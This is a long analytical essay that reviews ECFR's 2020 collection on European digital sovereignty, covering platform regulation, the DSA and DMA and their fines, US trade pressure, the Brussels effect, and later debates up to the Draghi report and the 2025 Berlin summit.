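Puddephatt's essay starts from the EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000, under which a company that hosted other people's material was not liable for illegal content if it removed the content promptly after learning of it. This suited businesses that only stored or carried material. Puddephatt argues that Facebook and Google do something else, because their algorithms track users and select what to show them. In this respect they are more like editors, who are responsible for what they publish, than telephone companies.

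The comparison between platforms and editors works for ranking but less well for liability. An editor chooses a few articles and can read them before publication, while a platform ranks an enormous number of posts automatically. Making platforms liable for every post would create the risk that they delete lawful speech to be safe, a concern raised at ECFR's London workshop.

Puddephatt also thought global bodies were unlikely to govern the internet. The United States favoured private organisations, China and Russia wanted states in charge, and the UN's Internet Governance Forum could only advise. He expected rules to come from the EU's slow, bureaucratic regulation of its own market, which was too valuable for foreign companies to leave. His example was a regulation on fairness between platforms and the businesses that use them. The EU had adopted it in June 2019, although he described it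 as not yet formally adopted. It began to apply on 12 July 2020.

The forecast has held up well. The EU, Britain and Australia have each passed their own major platform laws, while the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024 is not binding. Puddephatt mentions the possibility of three internets, run by American companies, the Chinese state and European regulators. In *The "European Way"*, Muñoz and Zenner (2025) still want something close to the third, a digital strategy based on European values as an alternative to American techno-capitalism and Chinese digital authoritarianism.

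### Torreblanca's duty of care

Torreblanca discusses disinformation. He argues that platforms favour emotional and divisive material because they earn money by keeping people's attention, and that a few organised accounts can then amplify this material. He cites an analysis of the 2019 European election campaign in Spain in which 0.05 per cent of users, whose behaviour looked automated, produced at least 10 per cent of the political content.

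As a remedy, Torreblanca proposed a duty of care, an idea British campaigners had developed. Platforms would have to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, much as employers must keep workplaces safe. Regulators would judge a company's precautions instead of holding it responsible for every post. He thought the EU could lead on this because American law protects speech more strongly and Congress had shown little interest in confronting the industry.

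He acknowledges the difficulties. He considers government censorship as bad an idea as leaving the decisions to companies, and he notes that two judges in the same country can disagree about what an online expression means. Limits on Facebook and Twitter had already pushed toxic content to WhatsApp, where it is harder to detect. Regulating platforms can also do little about people's appetite for false stories.

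He writes that Facebook mobilised an extra 340,000 voters in the "2019 US Congressional election" through an experiment on 61 million users. The date is wrong, as there was no nationwide congressional election in 2019. In *Social influence and political mobilization*, Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017) date the experiment to the 2010 congressional election. In the original study, published in *Nature* in 2012, most users saw a reminder to vote with pictures of friends who said they had voted. The researchers estimated that this produced about 60,000 votes directly and 280,000 more through the influence of friends. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting.

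The mistake over the date does not affect the finding, but in the experiment Facebook only encouraged people to vote and did not tell them whom to vote for. Torreblanca also says that Facebook looked into changing political opinions by reordering information about candidates, and cites a 2014 paper on "emotional contagion". That experiment changed how many positive or negative posts people saw and measured the mood of what they then wrote, but did not test their political opinions.

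### The Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act

The Commission proposed two laws in December 2020, five months after the collection appeared. The Digital Services Act (DSA), which deals with content, has applied in full since February 2024. It keeps the old protection from liability, so lawmakers did not treat platforms as editors. But it comes close to a duty of care for platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU:

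- They must assess the risks that their services create, including risks to elections and public debate, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.
- Independent auditors check their work each year.
- They must explain how their recommendations work and offer a feed that doesn't depend on profiling the user.
- They must give approved researchers access to data.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The law does not make disinformation illegal, which partly answers Torreblanca's worry about censorship. His worry about closed apps remains, because private messages on WhatsApp are still outside the stricter rules that the Commission applied to the app's public channels in January 2026.

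The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is closer to Puddephatt's concern that platforms favour their own services. It lists what the largest companies, called gatekeepers, must and must not do. For example, they may not rank their own products above rivals' products. Because these rules are set in advance, regulators don't have to prove each time that a practice harms competition. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

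By the end of 2025, the Commission had fined three companies under these laws and imposed a much larger fine on Google under ordinary competition law.

| Date | Company | Law | Fine | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500m | Stopping app developers from directing customers to offers elsewhere |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200m | Making users pay or accept the combination of their data for advertising |
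| September 2025 | Google | Competition law | €2.95bn | Favouring its own advertising technology |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120m | Misleading "verified" badges, a poor advertising archive and barriers to researchers |

Apple and Meta were each fined less than 0.2 per cent of their annual sales. The changes in their conduct may matter more. Apple revised its European terms for app developers, and Meta agreed to offer EU users the option of less personalised advertising from January 2026.

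### American pressure

In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules burdened American companies. In August he threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports. The Commission reportedly delayed the Google decision in September because its trade commissioner worried about the effect on tariff talks. Trump threatened a trade investigation as soon as the fine was public.

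The dispute worsened after the fine on X. American officials called it an attack on free speech, although the decision concerned transparency and deceptive design, not what users had posted. The US trade representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named SAP, Spotify and Mistral among the possible targets. On 23 December the State Department announced visa bans on Breton, the former commissioner, and four people from organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

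The EU did not repeal either law, but CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Losing Steam?* reports that Britain, Japan and South Korea, which had passed laws resembling the DMA, later narrowed their approach.

### Regulating without home-grown leaders

Foreign suppliers can respond to EU rules by withholding products. In 2024 Apple delayed its new AI features in the EU and blamed the DMA, while Meta held back a model that could handle images as well as text. Both companies had to adapt their established services because they already earned a great deal from European users, but they could wait to release new products, and Europeans had few equivalents of their own. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* repeats a different objection from critics, who ask what right Europe has to set rules for technologies in which it isn't competitive. This objection is weaker, since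 governments routinely set safety rules for imported cars and medicines.

This supports Hobbs's case for building technology, but home-grown companies do not necessarily make a government more willing to regulate. In 2020, Franke identified ethical AI as the subject on which France and Germany agreed most. In November 2023, during the final negotiations on the AI Act, the two countries and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models and proposed codes of conduct instead. By then France had Mistral to protect, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha.

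## The case for building technology, and how it was received

### The slogan

The main point in the summary of Hobbs's collection is that "referees do not win the game." In her closing note, Hobbs attributes the idea to an unnamed workshop participant, but Ortega, in his essay, credits Guntram Wolff, then director of Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels.

The phrase had appeared in Bruegel's *Europe may be the world's AI referee, but referees don't win*, published on 19 February 2020, the day the Commission released its plans for data and AI. In it, Wolff complained that the EU had been "more interested in writing the rules of AI than in winning the game". Five months later Hobbs wrote that Europe had been "more concerned with writing the rules of the game than playing it". The participant may have been Wolff or someone quoting him. But three of the four workshops took place before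 the article came out, and Hobbs does not say which one she means, so the phrase may already have been in use.

The two think tanks were close in any case. In 2019 Wolff and Shapiro had co-written a paper on Europe's economic sovereignty with ECFR's director, Mark Leonard, and others.

Wolff's article covered only AI. By his figures, 18 per cent of large European companies used AI at scale, and the world's 100 most promising AI start-ups included two from the EU and six from Britain. Hobbs applied the phrase to digital technology in general, including mobile networks, where Europe already had two of the leading companies.

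### The argument in steps

Hobbs and Shapiro don't set the argument out formally, but it depends on five claims:

1. Foreign companies obey EU rules because they want to sell in the EU market.
2. Rules alone do not make Europe rich, safe or in control of the technology it uses.
3. Europe's power to make rules for others will fade if it has no technology of its own.
4. A new wave of technology gives Europe a chance to catch up.
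5. Investment and industrial policy can take that chance without protectionism.

Therefore, the EU must become a technology superpower.

The argument can hold without the third claim. If rules leave Europe poorer or less safe, Europe has a reason to build technology even if the rest of the world keeps copying its rules.

### Why companies comply

American companies put up with European regulation because leaving Europe would cost them far more than complying. Burwell's figures show that their local affiliates supplied $180bn of information services in Europe in 2017, compared with $21bn in Latin America and $3bn in China.

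In *Europe's Quest for Technology Sovereignty*, an ECIPE paper of May 2020, Bauer and Erixon expect this advantage to shrink, citing a forecast that the EU's share of the world economy will fall to about 9 per cent by 2050. But a smaller share of a much larger economy is still a big market that few companies would give up. The more immediate weakness is that companies can hold back new products from the EU, as Apple and Meta did in 2024.

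### What rules cannot do

In the spring of 2020 Apple and Google, whose operating systems ran on over 90 per cent of smartphones, built a common system for apps that warned people who had been near someone with covid-19. Ortega cites it as a good example of systems that work together. But the companies also set terms for governments. France wanted its app to send data to a central server and asked Apple to relax its limits on Bluetooth, and Apple refused. European privacy law did not help France, since Apple's design was arguably more private.

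A more serious case came in 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft said it had not suspended services to the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

Bauer and Erixon argue that dependence matters less than Europeans think, because most of the economic benefit of a technology goes to the places that use it. They add that foreign cloud, payment and streaming services worked well during the lockdowns, while some national and EU systems failed. The argument is good on wealth but weaker on safety, because a foreign government can order a supplier to cut off a service that has worked perfectly until then. The paper also had support from the Computer & Communications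 Industry Association, a lobby that represents companies selling these services and that later opposed the EU's cloud proposal. That support doesn't make the paper's evidence wrong.

### Does rule-making power depend on technology?

Ortega thought the EU was unlikely to keep its influence over global rules unless it preserved or increased its capabilities. ECFR had recorded much the same idea at its Washington workshop in October 2019. In July of that year, the Commission's internal think tank had concluded that the EU had to repair its industrial and technological base to help shape global affairs.

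The spread of GDPR is the obvious evidence against this. In an April 2020 article for Project Syndicate, Bradford pointed out that Europe had none of the major technology companies but more often than not set the rules they operated under. Facebook, Google and Microsoft had each adopted a single global privacy policy that mirrored GDPR. Facebook, Twitter and YouTube also used the EU's definition of hate speech to decide what to remove worldwide.

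In her book of the same year, Bradford lists five conditions for the Brussels effect:

- The regulator has a large market.
- It has the expertise and the powers to enforce its rules.
- It is willing to make strict ones.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers.
- Companies find it cheaper to follow one standard everywhere than to keep several.

The list does not include a strong home industry. The last condition may also explain why the AI Act has spread less than GDPR. A company can release an AI model late in Europe, or leave out a feature there, more easily than it can run two separate systems for handling personal data. If so, the AI Act might have been received much the same way abroad even if Europe had many AI companies.

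Later writers have disagreed about how strong the Brussels effect is. Christakis (2020), in *'European Digital Sovereignty'*, calls the EU the most powerful global actor in digital regulation, and IE University's *Reclaiming the EU's Digital Sovereignty through Strategic Alliances* credits it with changing American companies' terms of service and spreading its standards to the Global South. FEPS's *Leveraging digital regulation for Strategic Autonomy* (2022), a brief from a centre-left foundation, finds the effect real but exaggerated and likely to erode. It mainly recommends building coalitions with other countries, because it expects unilateral rule-making to stop working.

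Having its own technology could still help Europe enforce its rules. A regulator will hesitate to shut out an American service if Europeans have no alternative, and the company knows this. But European companies also give a foreign government something to retaliate against, as Washington's threats over the fine on X showed. The claim that rule-making power fades without technology is therefore the weakest of the five, at least as a general rule.

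### The next wave

Oertel rejects the "persistent myth" that Europe can only choose between American and Chinese masters. She notes that the continent had 6.1 million software developers, compared with 4.3 million in the United States, and that European companies were critical to world supply chains, for example in the optics for chip-making machines. The first technology hub she names, London, was no longer in the EU. Ortega reports a general view that Europe was too far behind in the first two generations of AI and should concentrate on the next ones.

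In his article, Wolff raised a good objection to this. Access to data, he warned, could give existing AI companies a long-term advantage and make it ever harder for Europeans to develop their own. If he is right, companies that lead in one wave of technology have an advantage in the next.

This is roughly what happened. Generative AI arrived in late 2022 and favoured companies that already had large data centres, plenty of data and a lot of money. The Commission had placed much of its hope in the shift to edge computing, which has been slow.

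European leaders had also set this kind of goal before. Ortega recalls the "ill-fated" Lisbon strategy of 2000, which was supposed to make the EU the world's most competitive knowledge-based economy within ten years.

### Champions and white elephants

Shapiro agrees that the lack of large European technology companies is a serious disadvantage, but he is much less sure of the remedy. He writes that Europeans have tried to build such companies before and often ended up with "white elephants".

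He gives no examples, but there are several. In 2005 France and Germany announced Quaero, a search engine to rival Google. Germany soon left, and the project never produced a search engine that the public used. From 2012 the French government invested in two "sovereign" cloud companies, Cloudwatt and Numergy, which failed to win enough customers. Airbus is the usual example of success, but selling a small number of very expensive products to a few hundred customers is not much like running a search engine.

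Wolff also warned that state aid can easily lead to waste. He wanted more money for research and education, better conditions for entrepreneurs and a single market for industrial data. These policies are less likely to waste money because governments don't have to pick the winning company, but that also means governments can't guarantee that a winner will be European.

Shapiro adds that foreign competitors often buy promising European companies. Ortega gives the example of Kuka, a German robot maker that the Chinese appliance company Midea acquired in 2017. He reports that the previous Commission was working on a €100bn fund that could invest in strategic sectors and buy companies to keep them European-owned.

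That fund never appeared. In September 2022 von der Leyen announced a similar European Sovereignty Fund, but member states were unwilling to pay for it. In 2024 they agreed instead on a platform that mostly redirected existing EU money. The only new money was €1.5bn for defence.

The main problem may be the national regulations that still divide the single market, rather than money. Bauer and Erixon argue that this market is Europe's best source of autonomy. A start-up that has to deal with 27 legal systems grows more slowly than one in California. Bauer and Erixon want Europe to lead the world in innovation and "not just in regulation". This is very close to Hobbs's conclusion, but they would get there by removing barriers and staying open to foreign technology.

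### Burwell's digital fortress

Burwell asks whether the EU can pursue digital sovereignty without discriminating against foreign companies, and explains why Americans were suspicious. The United States had mostly treated the digital economy as an extension of the ordinary economy and applied existing laws to it, while the EU thought it raised new problems that needed new laws. Americans almost never used the term "digital sovereignty", and some asked from whom Europe wanted to be sovereign.

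She accepts that Europe's complaint was justified. The 2019 *Forbes* list of leading digital companies had 12 American firms in its top 20 and only one from the EU, Deutsche Telekom. But she warns that rules made to protect European citizens and companies could obstruct trade and even stifle Europe's ability to innovate.

Burwell had set out this warning at greater length a month earlier, with Kenneth Propp, in the Atlantic Council's *The European Union and the Search for Digital Sovereignty*. Their test for protectionism was whether EU rules treated European companies more favourably than others, and they found conflicting signals. Breton told the European Parliament that technological sovereignty was "not a protectionist concept", but on another occasion he said he wanted European data to go to European companies "in priority". Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition, argued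 that companies had to compete within Europe to succeed outside it.

By this test GDPR is not protectionist, because it applies equally to German and American companies. Paying for research or supercomputers need not be protectionist either. A rule requiring public bodies to buy European would be protectionist, and support for one has grown. In March 2025 nearly a hundred companies and organisations, including Airbus and the French cloud provider OVHcloud, asked the Commission for "Buy European" requirements in public purchasing. Their reason was plausible, since new suppliers need customers as well as grants, but they also stood to win the contracts.

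Burwell advised Washington to engage with EU legislation early, pass a federal privacy law and set up a joint Digital Council for US and EU leaders. In 2021 the two sides created a similar body, the EU-US Trade and Technology Council, but for ministers and commissioners rather than leaders. It last met in April 2024 and lapsed under Trump. Burwell had worried that the United States would neglect European digital policy, but in 2025 it paid a great deal of attention to it, mostly by making threats.

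### Is the EU a referee?

People judge referees by whether the game was fair, not by whether they won it. By that standard, the EU could regulate technology well without having any large technology companies. Governments regulate medicines for the sake of patients, even in countries that make none.

The comparison to a referee also leaves out part of what the EU does. A referee only applies the rules, while the EU also writes them and decides who may compete. This makes it more like a sports league, which can be rich and powerful without playing.

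Hobbs argues that Europeans care who leads in technology, because the leaders get most of the profits and can withdraw the technology. This is reasonable, but a government that regulates technology while promoting its own companies has a conflict of interest, as France and Germany did in the final negotiations on the AI Act.

### What would count as a superpower?

Much of the collection is about making better rules, despite the phrase "from rulemaker to superpower" in its title. Shapiro, summing up the essays, describes regulatory power as the EU's "clearest opportunity" to influence digital affairs abroad. Puddephatt calls regulation the one tool the EU has for shaping how the internet works, while Torreblanca and Franke see openings for regulation in social media and ethical AI. Hobbs, who calls for a tech superpower, also suggests that the EU keep using its regulatory power and export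 its model to other democracies.

Nobody in the collection defines "superpower". In the same paragraph, Hobbs says that Europe should become a "digital player in its own right", which is a much smaller ambition. Leonard, Wolff, Shapiro and others had been more precise in their 2019 paper. In a passage that Bauer and Erixon quote, they wrote that there is no such thing as technological independence in an open economy. They wanted the EU to master certain key technologies and to be a player in every field vital to its economic resilience.

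Ortega comes closest to offering a test of success. He suggests that at least two European companies should be among the world's ten largest technology companies by the end of the Commission's term, up from none in 2020.

When that Commission left office on 30 November 2024, none of the world's ten largest technology companies by market value was from the EU. The EU's two largest, the German software company SAP and ASML, were each worth less than $300bn, while the tenth-largest in the world was worth about $500bn. By the end of 2025, ASML had risen to a little over $400bn, but China's Tencent, then in tenth place, was worth about $700bn.

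Market value is a rough measure of power, however. ASML is the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, so Nvidia and Apple both depend on it indirectly. Yet the United States influences who may buy those machines. Under American pressure, the Netherlands has kept the most advanced ones out of China since 2019, and it later restricted some older ones too.

### Academic reception

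The collection does not seem to have had a full-length review. Academics have mostly cited it in passing. Scholars of EU cybersecurity listed it in 2022 as part of a still emerging literature on technological sovereignty, and Falkner, Heidebrecht and colleagues (2024) cite it in *Digital sovereignty* as an example of think tanks using the term. Their article introduces studies of nine areas of EU digital policy, in which the contributors found policy moving towards more control.

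Some other academic work on digital sovereignty suggests ways to improve the argument. Christakis separates two meanings of the term, the power to regulate and the ability to act without too much dependence on outsiders. On this view, the EU could already have the first but be far from having the second. Shapiro's definition, the ability to control technologies and their effects, covers both, which makes it easy to switch between them without noticing.

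*In Search of Digital Sovereignty and Strategic Autonomy* (Broeders, Cristiano and Kaminska, 2023) describes a different gap, between the EU's considerable economic and regulatory power and its limited authority in foreign policy, where member states guard their own powers and often disagree. Building a European Google would not close this gap. The EU's retreat in November 2026 from naming China as a source of digital risk fits this account well, since Europe had the companies to replace Huawei but its governments feared retaliation.

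In *Take back control?* (2021), Obendiek takes a middle position. Like Hobbs, she wants heavy public investment to back up the EU's regulation, but she thinks the EU should build on its strength in promoting norms rather than try to catch up by shutting others out.

### From ECFR to Draghi and Berlin

The report's argument continued most clearly in ECFR's own later work. Torreblanca co-wrote a 2022 ECFR paper on the geopolitics of technology, and then wrote *Control-Alt-Deliver* (2024) with Giorgos Verdi, which calls for a "digital grand strategy" for the EU. His 2020 essay had concentrated on regulating platforms, but by 2024 he and Verdi were stressing Europe's dependence on foreign technology and its shrinking share of the market.

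Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, published in September 2024, has much in common with Hobbs's argument. Draghi found that only four of the world's top 50 technology companies were European, and he called for extra investment of €750bn to €800bn a year across the economy. But he was harsher about regulation, which he considered one reason European companies stayed small. Hobbs had touched on this in 2020, when she described an "unhappy marriage" between Europe's rules-first approach and its hopes for home-grown technology. Draghi also thought it was too late to build European challengers to the big American cloud companies and wanted Europe to keep only a foothold in the most sensitive services.

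On 18 November 2025 Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, and Emmanuel Macron, the French president, held a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin. Companies at the summit pledged about €12bn of investment, while Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent well over $300bn on data centres and other capital projects that year. Member states endorsed a declaration that defined digital sovereignty as Europe's ability to act autonomously and choose its own solutions, while working with foreign partners where possible. This definition is close to ECFR's idea of strategic sovereignty.

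France and Germany also used the summit to ask for a year's delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules, and the Commission proposed a delay the next day. Hobbs had wanted investment to complement regulation, but by 2025 many European leaders thought they had to loosen the rules to get the investment.

None of this is evidence that the 2020 collection changed policy. Von der Leyen was calling for technological sovereignty in 2019, and Wolff's article and the Commission's digital package came out five months before the collection. ECFR was expressing a view already spreading in Brussels. Later events, especially Europe's dependence on American AI and Trump's threats, would probably have made that view popular even without the collection. The Atlantic Council's *Digital sovereignty* (2026) describes the idea as formerly niche and now mainstream, and names von der Leyen and Draghi among the leaders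 who have taken it up.

Even hostile writers now share part of Hobbs's argument. Lewis (2026), in *EU digital sovereignty is a grand delusion in a sharper suit*, accuses European leaders of using talk of sovereignty to avoid the long, difficult work of building power. He wants fewer burdens on start-ups, more patience and more "chokepoints" (technologies that other countries cannot do without). In his view, power will go to the countries that shape technology, not to those that only write rules for what others have built. Hobbs made much the same point in 2020, but she thought the EU could lead the work, while Lewis considers its institutions the main obstacle.
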